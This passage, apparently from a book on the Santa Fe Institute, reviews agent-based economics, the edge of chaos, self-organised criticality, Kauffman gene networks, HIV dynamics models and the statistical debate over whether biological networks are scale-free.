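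Many entrants wrote elaborate programs that learned or tried to predict their opponents. The winner, by the economist Todd Kaplan, mostly waited while others bargained, without learning or trying to predict them. It took the deal when the best bid and the best offer were close together, and it was quicker to trade as time ran out. Waiting revealed nothing about its own values, and the other programs had already found a reasonable price by the time it traded. But the strategy needs rivals that behave differently. In a market made up entirely of such programs, hardly any would name a price until the end.

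### Random traders as a null model

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, a 1993 paper by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder, showed that double auctions can work well without intelligent traders. The traders were programs that named random prices, with no memory, strategy or learning. Their only restriction was a budget constraint, which stopped buyers from bidding more than the good was worth to them and sellers from asking less than their cost. The markets achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as markets of human traders. Without the constraint, they did noticeably worse.

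A small example shows why. Three buyers value an item at £10, £8 and £3, and three sellers have costs of £2, £4 and £9. The best outcome is for the first two buyers to trade with the first two sellers, for a total gain of £12. If the £3 buyer gets the £2 seller's item instead, the total cannot exceed £7. Suppose buyers bid at random between zero and their value, and sellers ask at random between their cost and £20. The £3 buyer and the £2 seller can trade only if the bid is above £2 and the asking price is below £3. For any one pair of prices, the chance that their bid meets the asking price is under 1%, compared with about 18% for the £10 buyer and the £2 seller. The ban on trading at a loss and the auction's rules therefore favour the right trades even when traders choose their prices at random.

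An efficient double auction is thus poor evidence that its traders are clever, just as Zipf's law is poor evidence for a theory of language because random typing also produces it. Cleverness has more effect on who gets the profits, as Kaplan's program showed. It can also affect prices, since Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that random traders reach the theoretical equilibrium price only for some patterns of supply and demand.

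The null model later became a useful theory itself. In 2005 J. Doyne Farmer, Paolo Patelli and Ilija Zovko modelled a stock exchange where orders arrive at random, and compared the model with data on 11 London shares. Order arrival rates, put through the model, explained 96% of the variation between shares in the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and 76% of the variation in how fast prices spread out over time. Unlike the Minority Game's fat tails, these predictions concerned differences between particular shares, so each could have failed separately.

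### What economists took up

Arthur believes that the programme started a new approach, which he named "complexity economics". Arthur, Beinhocker and Stanger write in *Complexity Economics* that it has influenced economics and social science more broadly. Two of the three belonged to the programme. Arrow's late views give them some support. Arthur recalls that in 2014 Arrow, then 93, gave a long lecture at the institute showing point by point how general equilibrium failed to match real economies.

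The programme's own conference volumes suggest a more modest effect. In the introduction to the second volume, in 1997, Arthur, Lane and Steven Durlauf sharply contrasted the Santa Fe approach with standard theory. In the introduction to the third, in 2006, Durlauf and Lawrence Blume wrote that economics had absorbed Santa Fe's advances "without changing its fundamental nature". By then Samuel Bowles, the last director, had replaced the programme with one on behavioural sciences. Fontana thinks much of this change came from new people and aims, since researchers stayed only briefly and directors interpreted the job differently. She also doubts that standard theory can absorb adaptation and constant novelty without becoming a different kind of science.

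Some of the ideas did enter leading journals. In 1997 William Brock, who attended the 1987 meeting, and Cars Hommes published a model in *Econometrica* in which people switch between forecasting rules according to past success, much as they do in the El Farol model. But their model was small enough to analyse mathematically. Large simulations spread more slowly, partly because of prejudice and partly because their results can depend on details that readers never see, as the simulated stock market's results depended on its mutation step.

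### Forecasts checked against real economies

Reed had wanted better predictions, which the programme's early models could not give him because they did not represent any particular economy. A much larger agent-based model came closer. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023), Sebastian Poledna, Michael Miess, Hommes and Katrin Rabitsch simulated Austria with millions of individual households and firms, based on census data and national accounts. They compared its forecasts with those of a standard statistical model and a standard equilibrium model, using data that none of the models had been fitted to. The agent-based model was competitive with both. That is an achievement for a method many economists had dismissed, but it does not show that simulating agents improves forecasts. The forecasts were also retrospective, so the modellers could have known how the economy had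 turned out when they designed the model.

In May 2020, a group around Farmer at Oxford predicted that British output in the second quarter would be 21.5% below its level at the end of 2019. The official figure, published later, was 22.1%. Their model represented industries rather than individual people, and tracked how closures in one industry left others short of supplies or customers. They asked industry analysts which supplies each industry could temporarily do without, and found that assumptions about this strongly affected the results.

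One accurate total could be luck, since errors in different industries can cancel out, but the group also reported accurate forecasts for individual industries. But lockdown rules had already revealed much of the initial shock. Comparing the forecast with a null model that adds up the direct effects of closures and leaves out supply chains would show how much the network improved it.

Central banks have begun to use such models as well. In 2022 economists at the Bank of Canada and their colleagues, including Hommes and Poledna, introduced CANVAS, a Canadian model related to the Austrian one. They describe it as one of the first agent-based models of a whole economy that a central bank has used to support its projections. The Bank still uses conventional models alongside it.

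## Did the Santa Fe Institute find general laws of complex systems?

The economics programme was part of a larger ambition. *From Complexity to Perplexity* (1995), by the science journalist Horgan, quotes a lecture from around 1993 in which John Holland said that economies, ecologies, immune systems, embryos and computer networks share important features. His intuition was that general principles govern all these systems and point to ways of solving their problems. Researchers at or close to the institute proposed several such principles, some definite enough to test.

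### The edge of chaos

Christopher Langton looked for a general principle in cellular automata, which are among the simplest models of many interacting parts. An example is a ring of 149 cells, each either 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of the three cells on either side. These seven cells can form 128 (2^7) patterns, and a rule is a table that gives the next value for each pattern. Langton's parameter, λ, is the share of the table's entries that are 1. If λ is 0, every cell becomes 0 after one step. As λ rises towards 1/2, typical behaviour changes from frozen patterns to short cycles, then to long-lived irregular structures, and finally to apparent randomness.

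Researchers came to call the region just before randomness the edge of chaos. Langton argued that computation needs both memory and communication, and that rules capable of complex computation are most likely to lie in this region. Some researchers also proposed that natural selection pushes living things towards it.

Norman Packard tested both ideas in 1988 by evolving rules with a genetic algorithm. The task was to turn every cell in a row to whichever value, 0 or 1, was more common at the start. This is difficult because each update uses only seven cells, while the answer depends on the whole row. Packard began with rules spread evenly across all values of λ. After 100 generations, most had λ values near 0.24 or 0.83, close to the two values where he had found the change from order to chaos.

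Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, ran a similar experiment 30 times. Their rules had λ values clustered around 0.43 and 0.57, and none ended up near Packard's values. They explained why good rules for this task should have a λ close to 1/2. The task treats 0s and 1s alike, but a rule with a λ of 1/4 turns most patterns into 0s. On some rows with a slight majority of 1s, it will therefore remove 1s and give the wrong answer. The best rule they knew of, which other researchers had designed by hand, had a λ of exactly 1/2 and scored about 0.98, compared with 0.95 for the best evolved rule.

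Random changes also tend to move a population of rules towards the middle, because about 16 million times as many possible rules have a λ of 1/2 as have a λ of 1/4. When the three researchers switched selection off, most of the population drifted to the middle within ten generations.

They never found out why Packard's result was different. They could not get all the details of his program, and adding one feature he had used, a penalty for rules that were too similar, made no difference. They suspected that his program did something his paper had not mentioned, as Varela's simulated chemistry had.

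This leaves open whether the edge of chaos is ever important. The task was a poor test of the general idea whatever the result, because its symmetry fixes the best λ in advance. But the claim had lost its main experimental support, and λ was also a weak guide, since rules with the same λ can behave very differently. Mitchell complained to Horgan that supporters kept changing their definition. The Santa Fe Institute had helped pay for her re-examination, so it deserves some credit for testing its own ideas.

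### Self-organised criticality

The Ising magnet reaches its critical point only if someone sets the temperature correctly. In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that some systems get to a critical point by themselves. They called this self-organised criticality, and the idea was taken up in Santa Fe, where Bak joined the faculty. Their best-known example is a simulated sandpile on a square grid:

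- Drop a grain on a random square.
- If a square has more than three grains, move one to each of its four neighbours. Grains that cross the edge of the grid are lost.
- Repeat the second step until every square has three grains or fewer, then drop another grain.

A sparse pile fills up because few grains fall off the edge, while an overfull one loses grains in large avalanches. On a large grid, the pile settles at an average of 2.125 grains per square. One more grain may then do nothing or start an avalanche that crosses the whole grid. Bak believed avalanche sizes followed a power law, and he saw the same pattern in earthquakes, share prices and the extinction of species.

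Real sand did not follow the predicted power law. Sidney Nagel and others at the University of Chicago found that their sandpile alternated between stillness and large avalanches. A 1996 experiment with rice produced a power law with long grains but not with rounder ones. So whether the law held depended on the shape of the grains, which should not matter if the law is universal.

The original model has problems too. *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015) reports that physicists have never fully determined how its avalanche sizes scale. Later models, such as the Manna model and the Oslo model of the rice pile, behave much more as the theory requires. For example, the Manna model gives the same exponents on differently shaped grids.

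Several of these reviewers had spent years working on the idea. They defend its core claim that some systems can tune themselves to a critical point, but reject the broader claims that this process causes all fractals or all power laws. Many papers treated any power law as evidence of self-organised criticality, but some sandpile models produce power-law avalanches without any correlation between distant parts of the pile. The reviewers found no unambiguous evidence for even the core claim outside computer models.

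The idea is still useful in plasma physics. In solar flares, the Earth's magnetosphere and experimental fusion reactors, energy builds up slowly and then escapes in bursts of many sizes. A plasma can become unstable in so many ways that simulating each one in detail is often impractical. The sandpile model gave physicists a reason to measure how burst sizes are distributed. Watkins and colleagues argue that such observations can remain valuable even if the original theory is abandoned.

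Biologists were less receptive, partly because of Bak's manner. He published an essay called "Is biology too difficult for biologists?", and some scientists saw the whole enterprise as an attempted "hostile takeover". Shalizi and Bill Tozier, then at the institute, replied with a parody called "A simple model of the evolution of simple models of evolution".

### Kauffman's gene networks

Stuart Kauffman proposed his best-known model in 1969, before the institute existed. It represents a cell as a network of N genes, each either on or off. Each gene receives inputs from K others chosen at random, and a random table determines whether it will be on or off for each combination of inputs. All the genes update at the same time. Because the network has finitely many possible states, it must eventually settle into a single state or a repeating cycle of states, either of which is called an attractor.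 Kauffman suggested that each attractor corresponds to a type of cell, which would explain how liver and nerve cells can differ despite having the same genes.

Suppose one gene is flipped from off to on. It feeds into K other genes on average, and because their tables are random, each has a 1/2 chance of responding. The disturbance therefore spreads to K/2 genes. If K is 1 it soon dies out, and if K is 3 it can spread through the network. The critical point is at K = 2, where each change causes one more on average. (This assumes that the tables contain 0s and 1s in equal proportions.)

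In early simulations of critical networks, the number of attractors seemed to grow as √N, where N is the number of genes. If each attractor corresponds to a cell type, an organism with four times as many genes would have only twice as many cell types. Kauffman saw a similar relation between the amount of DNA in different organisms and their number of cell types. The match was exciting because it suggested that physics could explain a basic fact about organisms without natural selection.

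The match was an artefact of limited computing power. As Drossel recounts in *On the number of attractors in random Boolean networks*, the estimated growth in the number of attractors rose from √N to linear, and then to faster than linear, as computers improved. Samuelsson and Troein proved in *The Number of Attractors in Kauffman Networks* that the number grows faster than any power of N. Earlier simulations had missed most attractors because they started from random states, and most attractors can be reached from only a tiny fraction of states. For critical networks with one input per gene, *Number of attractors in the critical Kauffman model is exponential* (2023) proves that the number grows as about 1.213^N, doubling with every three or four genes added.

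Many of these attractors exist only because the genes update in perfect step. For example, suppose two genes switch each other off. If one is on and the other off, they stay that way, which gives two attractors. If both are off, both turn on, then both turn off, and this cycle repeats forever, which gives a third. But if one gene reacts slightly sooner, it turns on and keeps the other off, and the cycle disappears. Real genes have no common clock to keep them in step. *Parity and time-reversal elucidate both decision-making in empirical models and attractor scaling* (2020) explains that when genes update one at a time in random order, the number of attractors does grow as a power law. The exponent is at most about 1.39, but its exact value is still unknown, so this doesn't establish that the number grows as the square root of the number of genes.

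Kauffman's broader proposal, that living cells operate near the critical point, is still open. In 2018 Bryan Daniels, Kauffman and colleagues examined 67 models that biologists had built from experiments on gene and protein circuits, and found that all of them were close to critical. They measured how far a small disturbance spreads in one step. In 2023 Kyu Hyong Park, Réka Albert and colleagues followed disturbances for much longer in 72 such models. Most disturbances died out, and those that persisted often had little effect on the cell's overall behaviour, so the researchers concluded that cells are far from the edge of chaos. Both studies tested biologists' models of cells, which may leave out links that nobody has found yet.

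### A contested law of metabolism

The institute's strongest candidate for a law relates an animal's metabolic rate to its body mass. In 1997 the physicist Geoffrey West and the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist proposed an explanation for the old observation that metabolic rate grows roughly as mass to the power 3/4. At that rate, an animal 10,000 times heavier than another would use only 1,000 times as much energy. They derived the exponent from the way blood vessels branch, assuming that the network reaches the whole body, ends in capillaries of the same size in every species and wastes as little energy as possible.

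Unlike the edge of chaos, this theory gives a number and a mechanism that biologists can test separately, and the results have been mixed. In 2003, Craig White and Roger Seymour found that an exponent of 2/3 fitted mammals better once they allowed for differences such as body temperature. In 2010, Tom Kolokotrones and colleagues found that the relation for mammals curves, so no single exponent describes it. Biologists still use and debate the theory.

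### The HIV model that changed treatment

Medicine did adopt one result from the same circle, though it was not presented as a general law. HIV usually takes about ten years to cause AIDS, and for most of that time the amount of virus in the blood hardly changes. This seemed to suggest that the virus multiplied slowly, though the amount would also hold steady if the virus multiplied quickly and the body cleared it equally fast. In the same way, the water in a bath stays level when it drains as fast as the tap runs. Turning off the tap and timing the fall shows how fast the water was flowing.

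New drugs called protease inhibitors made a similar experiment possible. Ho, Neumann and colleagues (1995), in *Rapid Turnover of Plasma Virions and CD4 Lymphocytes in HIV-1 Infection*, gave one to 20 patients, and the amount of virus halved about every two days. Two groups discovered this rapid turnover independently, and Richardson (1996), in *Vaccine Dreams*, considered it the biggest AIDS research report of 1995.

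That figure mixed two processes, the removal of virus from the blood and the death of the cells producing it. To separate them, Perelson, Neumann and colleagues (1996), in *HIV-1 Dynamics in Vivo*, took 15 measurements in a week from each of five patients on the drug ritonavir. Their model has two equations:

dI/dt = kTV − δI

dV/dt = NδI − cV.

Here I is the number of infected cells producing virus, V is the amount of virus in the blood, and T is the number of uninfected cells it can attack. The constant k sets how easily the virus infects cells, δ is the rate at which infected cells die, N is the number of virus particles each one produces in its lifetime, and c is the rate at which the body clears those particles. Like the earlier flu model, this is a mean-field model.

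Before treatment V is constant, so production, NδI, must equal clearance, cV. Both could be fast or both slow. Ritonavir breaks the balance. Infected cells go on releasing particles, but the new ones can't infect anything. The older, infectious particles disappear as e^(−ct), and they infect some more cells before they are gone. If the drug works perfectly and T stays constant, the total amount of virus is

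V(t) = V₀e^(−ct) + [cV₀/(c − δ)] × {[c/(c − δ)](e^(−δt) − e^(−ct)) − δte^(−ct)},

where V₀ is the amount at the start. Since c is much larger than δ, every term containing e^(−ct) becomes negligible after a few days, and the virus then falls as e^(−δt). The slope of this later fall gives δ. The shape of the curve in the first day or two, when the virus declines more slowly, gives c. The 1995 study had taken measurements only every three days and missed this slow start.

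The average clearance rate, c, was 3.07 per day, so half the virus in the blood disappears about every six hours. Infected cells had a half-life of about 1.6 days. In one patient the team checked c by measuring how fast the blood lost its ability to infect cells in the laboratory, and got 3.0 per day, within the model's wide range of 1.4 to 3.8 for that patient. Multiplying c by the amount of virus in each patient's body fluids gave an average production of 10.3 billion particles a day. Perelson and colleagues described these as minimum estimates, and later experiments that removed virus from the blood at a known rate put the virus's half-life nearer to one hour.

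These numbers explained why single drugs kept failing. HIV's genome has about 10,000 bases, and each has roughly a 1 in 29,000 chance of changing when the virus copies itself. With so much copying, every possible single mutation arises many times a day, so a virus resistant to any one drug may well exist before treatment begins. Three particular mutations would occur together in only about one copy in 25 trillion. The 1996 paper therefore called the failure of single drugs inevitable and argued for early treatment with several potent drugs at once. Doctors already used combinations against cancer and some infections, and the model gave them a quantitative reason to do the same against HIV.

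The model was less reliable when researchers extended it to parts of the body they could not measure. In 1997 Los Alamos National Laboratory's *New Data, Analysis Provide Important Insight Into Behavior of HIV in Body* announced that combination treatment could clear the virus from the main known sites of infection in two or three years. The researchers warned that the virus might survive elsewhere, and it did, in long-lived resting immune cells, so patients still need treatment for life.

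The Santa Fe Institute can claim only part of the credit. Alan Perelson had worked at Los Alamos since 1974 and led its theoretical biology group. He was also an external professor at the institute, where he directed the theoretical immunology programme, and he said it had advanced the team's discussions. The institute issued the 1995 and 1996 papers as working papers. But the patients and measurements came from David Ho's group at the Aaron Diamond AIDS Research Center in New York, and the 1996 paper does not list the institute among its funders.

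### Horgan's charge and the replies

Horgan argued in a 1995 article that the search for a unified theory of complex systems was failing. He thought researchers had wrongly inferred that because simple rules can produce complicated patterns on a computer, simple rules must also lie behind the many complicated patterns in the world. Some of the harshest criticism he quoted came from insiders. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who had helped found the institute, complained of a "reminiscence syndrome", in which researchers noticed that a simulation looked like something in nature and immediately treated it as a good model. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who had visited twice, called artificial life, the attempt to create lifelike systems on computers, "basically a fact-free science".

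Maynard Smith had made much the same complaint in a friendly debate with Kauffman. According to the institute's bulletin, which Harper (1996) quoted on a mailing list, Maynard Smith said he could spend a whole week in Santa Fe without hearing a single fact, and Kauffman answered, "Now that's a fact!"

Brian Arthur told Horgan that journalists were responsible for 90% of the exaggerated claims. That is hard to accept, because Bak predicted in the same article that economics, psychology and evolutionary biology would become hard sciences within years. Other researchers conceded the main point. Mitchell said she didn't even know what a unified theory would mean. Philip Anderson believed in broad principles, such as those of thermodynamics, but warned against expecting a principle that works at one level to work at all levels.

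People connected with the institute have since defended a more modest position. In *Complexity: A Guided Tour* (2009), Mitchell responded to Horgan by comparing the field to the study of heat before Sadi Carnot, when scientists still lacked the right concepts. Anderson wrote in 2011 that self-organised criticality was not "the right and unique solution" to the problems it addressed, but he valued it as an example of the kind of generalisation that physics needed. In *The Chaoplexity Delusion* (2024), Horgan still says that the field has produced tools that work well in some contexts but no new fundamental laws.

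Horgan has been right about general laws so far. But in *A Talk by John Horgan* he also listed a cure for AIDS among the inflated claims of Santa Fe researchers. There is still no such cure, yet the HIV work helped change how doctors treat the disease. Horgan's 1995 article did not mention that work, although the first paper had appeared five months earlier.

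## Are biological networks scale-free?

In 1999, four years after Horgan wrote that the search for general laws was failing, the physicists Barabási and Albert proposed another one. They reported in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* that the degrees of several very different networks follow a power law, and they expected the same of genes and proteins. Within two years their group had announced power laws in metabolic and protein networks. Many of these claims later failed statistical tests, at least under a strict definition of a power law. Claims about protein networks are especially hard to test because the maps of protein interactions are incomplete and biased towards well-studied proteins.

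### Growth and preference

The largest network in the 1999 paper was made up of 325,729 web pages and had an exponent of about 2.1. The next largest was made up of 212,250 film actors, linked if they had appeared in the same film, and had an exponent of about 2.3. The power grid of the western United States had 4,941 nodes and an exponent of about 4. The standard model of a random network, by the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, could not produce such distributions. It links every pair of nodes with the same probability, so most nodes have close to the average number of links and there are practically no hubs.

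Barabási and Albert's network starts with a few nodes and grows by one node at each step. Each new node links to m existing nodes, and the chance of linking to a particular node is proportional to the number of links it already has. A node with 20 links is therefore ten times as likely to receive the next one as a node with two.

The exponent follows from a short calculation. After t steps there are about mt links. Each link has two ends, so the degrees add up to 2mt. A node with k links receives a share k/(2mt) of the m new links, so it gains k/(2t) links per step on average. A node that arrived at step s with m links then has

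k = m√(t/s).

For example, after 10,000 steps, a node that arrived at step 100 has about 10m links. A node has more than k links only if it arrived before step m²t/k². Since nodes arrive at a steady rate, the share of nodes that old is m²/k². With m = 5, about 1% of nodes have more than 50 links. The frequency of degree k itself is the rate at which this share falls as k increases:

P(k) = 2m²/k³.

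The exponent is 3 whatever the value of m.

Barabási and Albert also removed each assumption in turn and found that their model needs both. Without the preference for well-linked nodes, the degrees followed an exponential curve and the large hubs disappeared. Without growth, the network kept gaining links until every node was linked to every other.

*Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) traces the idea of preference to earlier models of "cumulative advantage", including one that Derek de Solla Price published in 1976. Barabási and Albert's model did not match all the measured exponents, which ranged from 2.1 to 4. They noted that if a fraction p of the links have a direction, the exponent becomes 3 − p. That could explain the exponents for the web and the actors, but not the one for the power grid.

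### From the web to the cell

A cell's metabolism is a network of chemical reactions that turn some substances into others. In *The large-scale organization of metabolic networks* (2000), Jeong, Tombor and colleagues, including Barabási and Albert, examined this network in 43 organisms: 32 bacteria, six archaea and five eukaryotes (the group that includes plants and animals). They treated each substance as a node and counted separately the reactions that produced it and those that consumed it. In the bacterium *E. coli*, both counts seemed to follow a power law with an exponent of 2.2, and the other organisms looked similar.

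They also simulated damage to *E. coli*'s network. When they removed substances at random, the average distance between the remaining ones hardly changed, but it rose quickly when they removed the hubs first. This seemed to explain why bacteria survive so many random mutations. They suggested that scale-free structure "may represent a common blueprint" for all the interactions in a cell. In 2001 the group described the network of yeast proteins that bind to one another as scale-free too.

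If cells, websites and film casts all had the same kind of network, the same simple process might have produced those networks. Physicists found this plausible because power laws were already central to their work on phase transitions, fractals and self-organised criticality, as Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks* (2018) explains.

Gene duplication offered a biological mechanism for preferential attachment. Cells sometimes copy a gene by accident, and the protein made from the copy at first binds to the same partners as the original. Suppose one protein has 30 partners and another has three. If every gene is equally likely to be copied, the first protein is ten times as likely to gain a partner this way, because it has ten times as many partners that can be copied. Proteins with many partners therefore gain more, although nothing in the cell compares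 how many partners they have. In *Local network growth*, Vazquez (2026) argues that local rules of this kind lie behind preferential attachment in general, including in citations and friendships.

### How to fit a power law

Jeong and colleagues relied on histograms with logarithmic axes, where a straight line is only weak evidence of a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew samples of 100 numbers from a power law, an exponential distribution and a lognormal distribution, and all three looked roughly straight. (A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, which often happens when many random factors multiply together.)

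Even when the data do follow a power law, the slope of the fitted line can be badly wrong. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, but a line fitted to the histogram gave 1.5, with a stated error of only 0.1. The estimate was too low because most of the bars for the largest values contain one case or none, and an ordinary line fit gives them as much weight as bars containing thousands.

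A better method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. For n values of x, all at or above a minimum x_min, the formula is

α = 1 + n/Σ ln(x/x_min).

The sum divided by n is the average logarithm of how far the values lie above the minimum. A power law with a smaller exponent has more very large values, so this average is higher.

Suppose five proteins have 10, 12, 15, 20 and 40 partners, and x_min is 10. Dividing by 10 and taking logarithms gives 0, 0.18, 0.41, 0.69 and 1.39, which add up to 2.67. The estimate is 1 + 5/2.67, or about 2.9. However, this formula assumes that x can take any value, whereas a protein can't have 10.3 partners. A simple correction is to replace x_min with x_min − ½, which is 9.5 here. The sum rises to 2.92 and α falls to 2.7. (Ignoring this problem can be disastrous when x_min is small. In the test with 10,000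 whole numbers, the uncorrected formula gave 4.46.)

The standard error is roughly (α − 1)/√n, which is about 0.8 for these five proteins. Removing the protein with 40 partners would raise the estimate from 2.7 to 3.7. Clauset and colleagues suggest using at least 50 values.

### How to test a power law

The formula gives an exponent for any data, including data that do not follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues therefore add two checks. They first choose x_min by trying many values and keeping the one where the fitted curve and the data agree best. The goodness-of-fit check then works as follows:

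- Measure the largest gap between the data and the fitted power law.
- Generate thousands of artificial data sets that really do follow that power law above x_min.
- Fit each artificial set in the same way and measure its own largest gap.
- Count the share of artificial sets that fit worse than the real data. This share is the p-value.

If p is below 0.1, the data fit the power law worse than chance would normally explain, and the power law is rejected. A high p-value from a small sample is weak evidence for a power law, because small samples nearly always pass the test.

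The second check compares the power law with an alternative such as the lognormal. The researcher fits both distributions to the data and calculates how probable the data would be under each. The distribution that makes the data more probable counts as the better fit, unless the difference is small enough to be due to chance, in which case the comparison is inconclusive.

A power law passed the test on a partial map of yeast proteins (p = 0.31), but the fit covered only proteins with at least five partners, about 200 of the 1,846 in the map. Comparing it with a lognormal favored neither distribution. The exponent was 3.1, although earlier researchers had reported 2.44 from the same data. The power law failed the test on a map of *E. coli*'s metabolism (p = 0.00).

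The strength of evidence for a scale-free network depends heavily on which alternative the power law is compared with. *Hyperbolic Graph Embeddings Reveal the Host-Pathogen Interactome* (2025) calls a network of interactions between microbial and host proteins scale-free because a power law fits it far better than an exponential. An exponential distribution predicts hardly any large hubs, so almost any network with hubs would pass that test. The lognormal would have been a harder comparison.

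### Tests on nearly a thousand networks

Critics in biology had raised statistical and theoretical objections early on. In 2005 Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian of science trained as a physicist, argued that power laws were neither new nor rare and that many mechanisms produce them, as Newman also argued. The following year Raya Khanin and Ernst Wit tested ten published biological networks and rejected the power law for all ten.

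Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, ran a much larger test on 928 network data sets, about half of them biological. A single data set can yield several versions of a network. In a network of citations, for instance, a researcher can count the links a paper receives, the links it makes, or both. Broido and Clauset compared the power law with four alternatives and sorted the data sets by the strength of the evidence:

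| Category | Requirement | Share of data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Super-Weak | No alternative beats the power law in at least half of the versions, though the power law itself may fit badly | 46% |
| Weakest | The power law passes the goodness-of-fit check in at least half of the versions | 29% |
| Weak | As Weakest, with at least 50 nodes in the part that follows the power law | 19% |
| Strong | As Weak and Super-Weak, with an exponent between 2 and 3 in at least half of the versions | 10% |
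| Strongest | As Strong, but in nearly all of the versions | 4% |
| Not Scale Free | Neither Super-Weak nor Weakest | 49% |

The lognormal fitted better than the power law in 48% of data sets and worse in 12%, and the two tied in the remaining 40%. Broido and Clauset emphasise that the lognormal did at least as well in 88%, but the power law also did at least as well in 52%. These two shares add up to more than 100% because both include the ties.

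The Not Scale Free category contains 63% of the biological networks, a higher share than average, largely because of fungi and slime moulds. Their growth patterns make up 28% of the whole collection, and all of them are in this category. A fungus spreads over a surface, so each junction can connect only to a few neighbours, and there was little reason to expect huge hubs. Without these networks, only about a fifth of the biological data sets would be Not Scale Free, and about one in eight would be in the Strongest category.

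Most of the networks in the Strongest category were metabolic, the kind that Jeong and colleagues had studied. This does not show that all metabolic networks are scale-free. Smith, Kim and Walker (2021) applied the same methods to biochemical networks in *Scarcity of scale-free topology is universal across biochemical networks* and found few that qualified as scale-free.

### Is the strict definition unfair?

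Barabási responded to the preprint of this study in 2018 with *Love is All You Need*. He pointed out that soon after the 1999 paper, theorists had explained why exponents differ, so it was wrong to look for a single simple formula. He also plotted four networks, including the yeast proteins, beside the curve that a random network would give, and remarked that nobody needs sophisticated statistics to see that the random curve does not fit. He is right, but a random network is easy to rule out, and the critics were asking whether a power law fits better than other distributions with hubs.

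The network scientist Petter Holme had worked on scale-free networks himself and was more willing to accept the criticism. In *me and power laws* (2018), he wrote that the crude early methods were less of a problem than the claim that they revealed exact laws. He joked that power laws would be abundant if anything that looked like a straight line when "you squint from the side of a computer screen" counted as one. In *Rare and everywhere* (2019), he suggested that better terminology could settle much of the dispute. *Six Decades Post-Discovery of Taylor's Power Law* (2025) reports that he thinks it matters much more whether a distribution has a heavy tail than whether it passes a test for a power law.

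The most technical reply, *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* (Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2018), compares a pure power law to motion without friction, which nobody expects to see on Earth. Even the Barabási–Albert model does not give a pure power law. The formula 2m²/k³ is an approximation, and the exact frequencies are proportional to 1/[k(k + 1)(k + 2)]. With m = 1, nodes with one link are four times as common as nodes with two, whereas a pure power law with exponent 3 would make them eight times as common. The difference from a pure power law shrinks as the degree rises, and nodes with 100 links are about 7.9 times as common as nodes with 200.

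Voitalov and colleagues therefore allow

P(k) = ℓ(k)k^−γ,

where γ is the exponent and ℓ(k) is any function that changes very slowly when k is large. The distribution can then have any shape at low degrees, provided it approaches a power law far out in the tail. They applied three methods of estimating the exponent to 115 networks with more than 1,000 nodes. A network counted as a power law if all three gave an exponent below 5, a limit they call completely arbitrary. By this standard, 49% of the undirected networks qualified.

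The looser definition is standard in statistics and suits networks that grow by messy processes, but it describes what would happen in an infinitely large network. Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge that no hypothesis test can decide whether a finite set of degrees came from such a distribution, because some function ℓ can always account for any discrepancy. Under this definition, no data could contradict a general law that biological networks are scale-free, so the law has not passed a severe test.

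### What depends on the definition?

Some famous results about scale-free networks depend on the exponent. If it is between 2 and 3, the variance of the degrees grows without limit as the network gets larger. In certain idealised networks, a disease can then persist however slowly it spreads, and removing any fixed fraction of the nodes at random leaves the network connected. Neither result holds exactly for a finite network. Broido and Clauset also looked for this growth in variance across their collection, but networks with a few hundred nodes often had more uneven degrees than networks thousands of times larger.

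Estimates of the exponent are also less certain than they look. In *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, Wang (2026) studied 3,440 lists of degrees from Broido and Clauset's collection. Many nodes in a network have the same degree, and a common fitting method may include only some of the nodes at x_min. In 9.9% of the fits, changing how many of these tied nodes were included could move the exponent across 3, the value above which the variance is finite. Broido and Clauset avoided splitting ties, but for 10.6% of the lists, their method and the one Wang examined still gave exponents on opposite sides of 3.

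A network can have enormous hubs without being scale-free, for example if its degrees are lognormal. A biologist can identify the best-connected proteins without fitting a curve. (Whether a cell can survive without its hubs is a separate question.) Broido and Clauset accept that scale-free models can be useful for some calculations about epidemics even when the real network merely has a heavy tail.

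A claim about how a network grew needs different evidence. Barabási and Albert suggested testing it directly by following nodes over time to see whether their degrees grow as their model predicts. For proteins, biologists can compare related species to see whether copied genes keep their old partners.

### Maps with missing proteins

All these tests take the map of a network as given. Biologists are still far from a complete map of which human proteins bind to one another, and the missing parts can change the shape of the degree distribution.

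In a random sample containing a fraction p of the proteins, a protein with k partners keeps about pk of them. *The effects of incomplete protein interaction data on structural and evolutionary inferences* gives an example in which the largest hub has 283 partners in the full network but only about 57 in a 20% sample. In the same sample, a protein with three partners has a 51% chance (0.8³) of losing them all and disappearing from the network.

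Michael Stumpf, Carsten Wiuf and Robert May showed in 2005 that such a sample of a scale-free network is not itself scale-free. *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) notes that the sample still approaches a power law at very high degrees, so whether it counts as scale-free again depends on the definition. It could fail Broido and Clauset's test and pass Voitalov's.

Sampling can also make a degree distribution look like a power law. In a random network, most nodes have close to the average degree, so the distribution has a peak. *Deducing topology of protein-protein interaction networks from experimentally measured sub-networks* describes work by Han and colleagues in which sparse sampling removes this peak and leaves a falling curve that looks scale-free. But the paper argues that the peak disappears only if the average degree in the sample is below 2, and that most measured maps are above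 that. The yeast map that Clauset and colleagues tested had an average degree of 2.34, not far above 2.

The effect also depends on how researchers sample the network. *Topological and statistical analyses of gene regulatory networks* found that networks of genes that switch one another on and off stay scale-free if researchers sample links instead of nodes, but real experiments don't sample either at random.

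### Famous proteins

To find a protein's partners, researchers commonly use it as "bait" and see which other proteins stick to it. They use some proteins as bait far more often than others, especially those involved in cancer. Each experiment produces some false partners, so a protein that is often used as bait can look like a hub on the map even if it isn't one in the cell.

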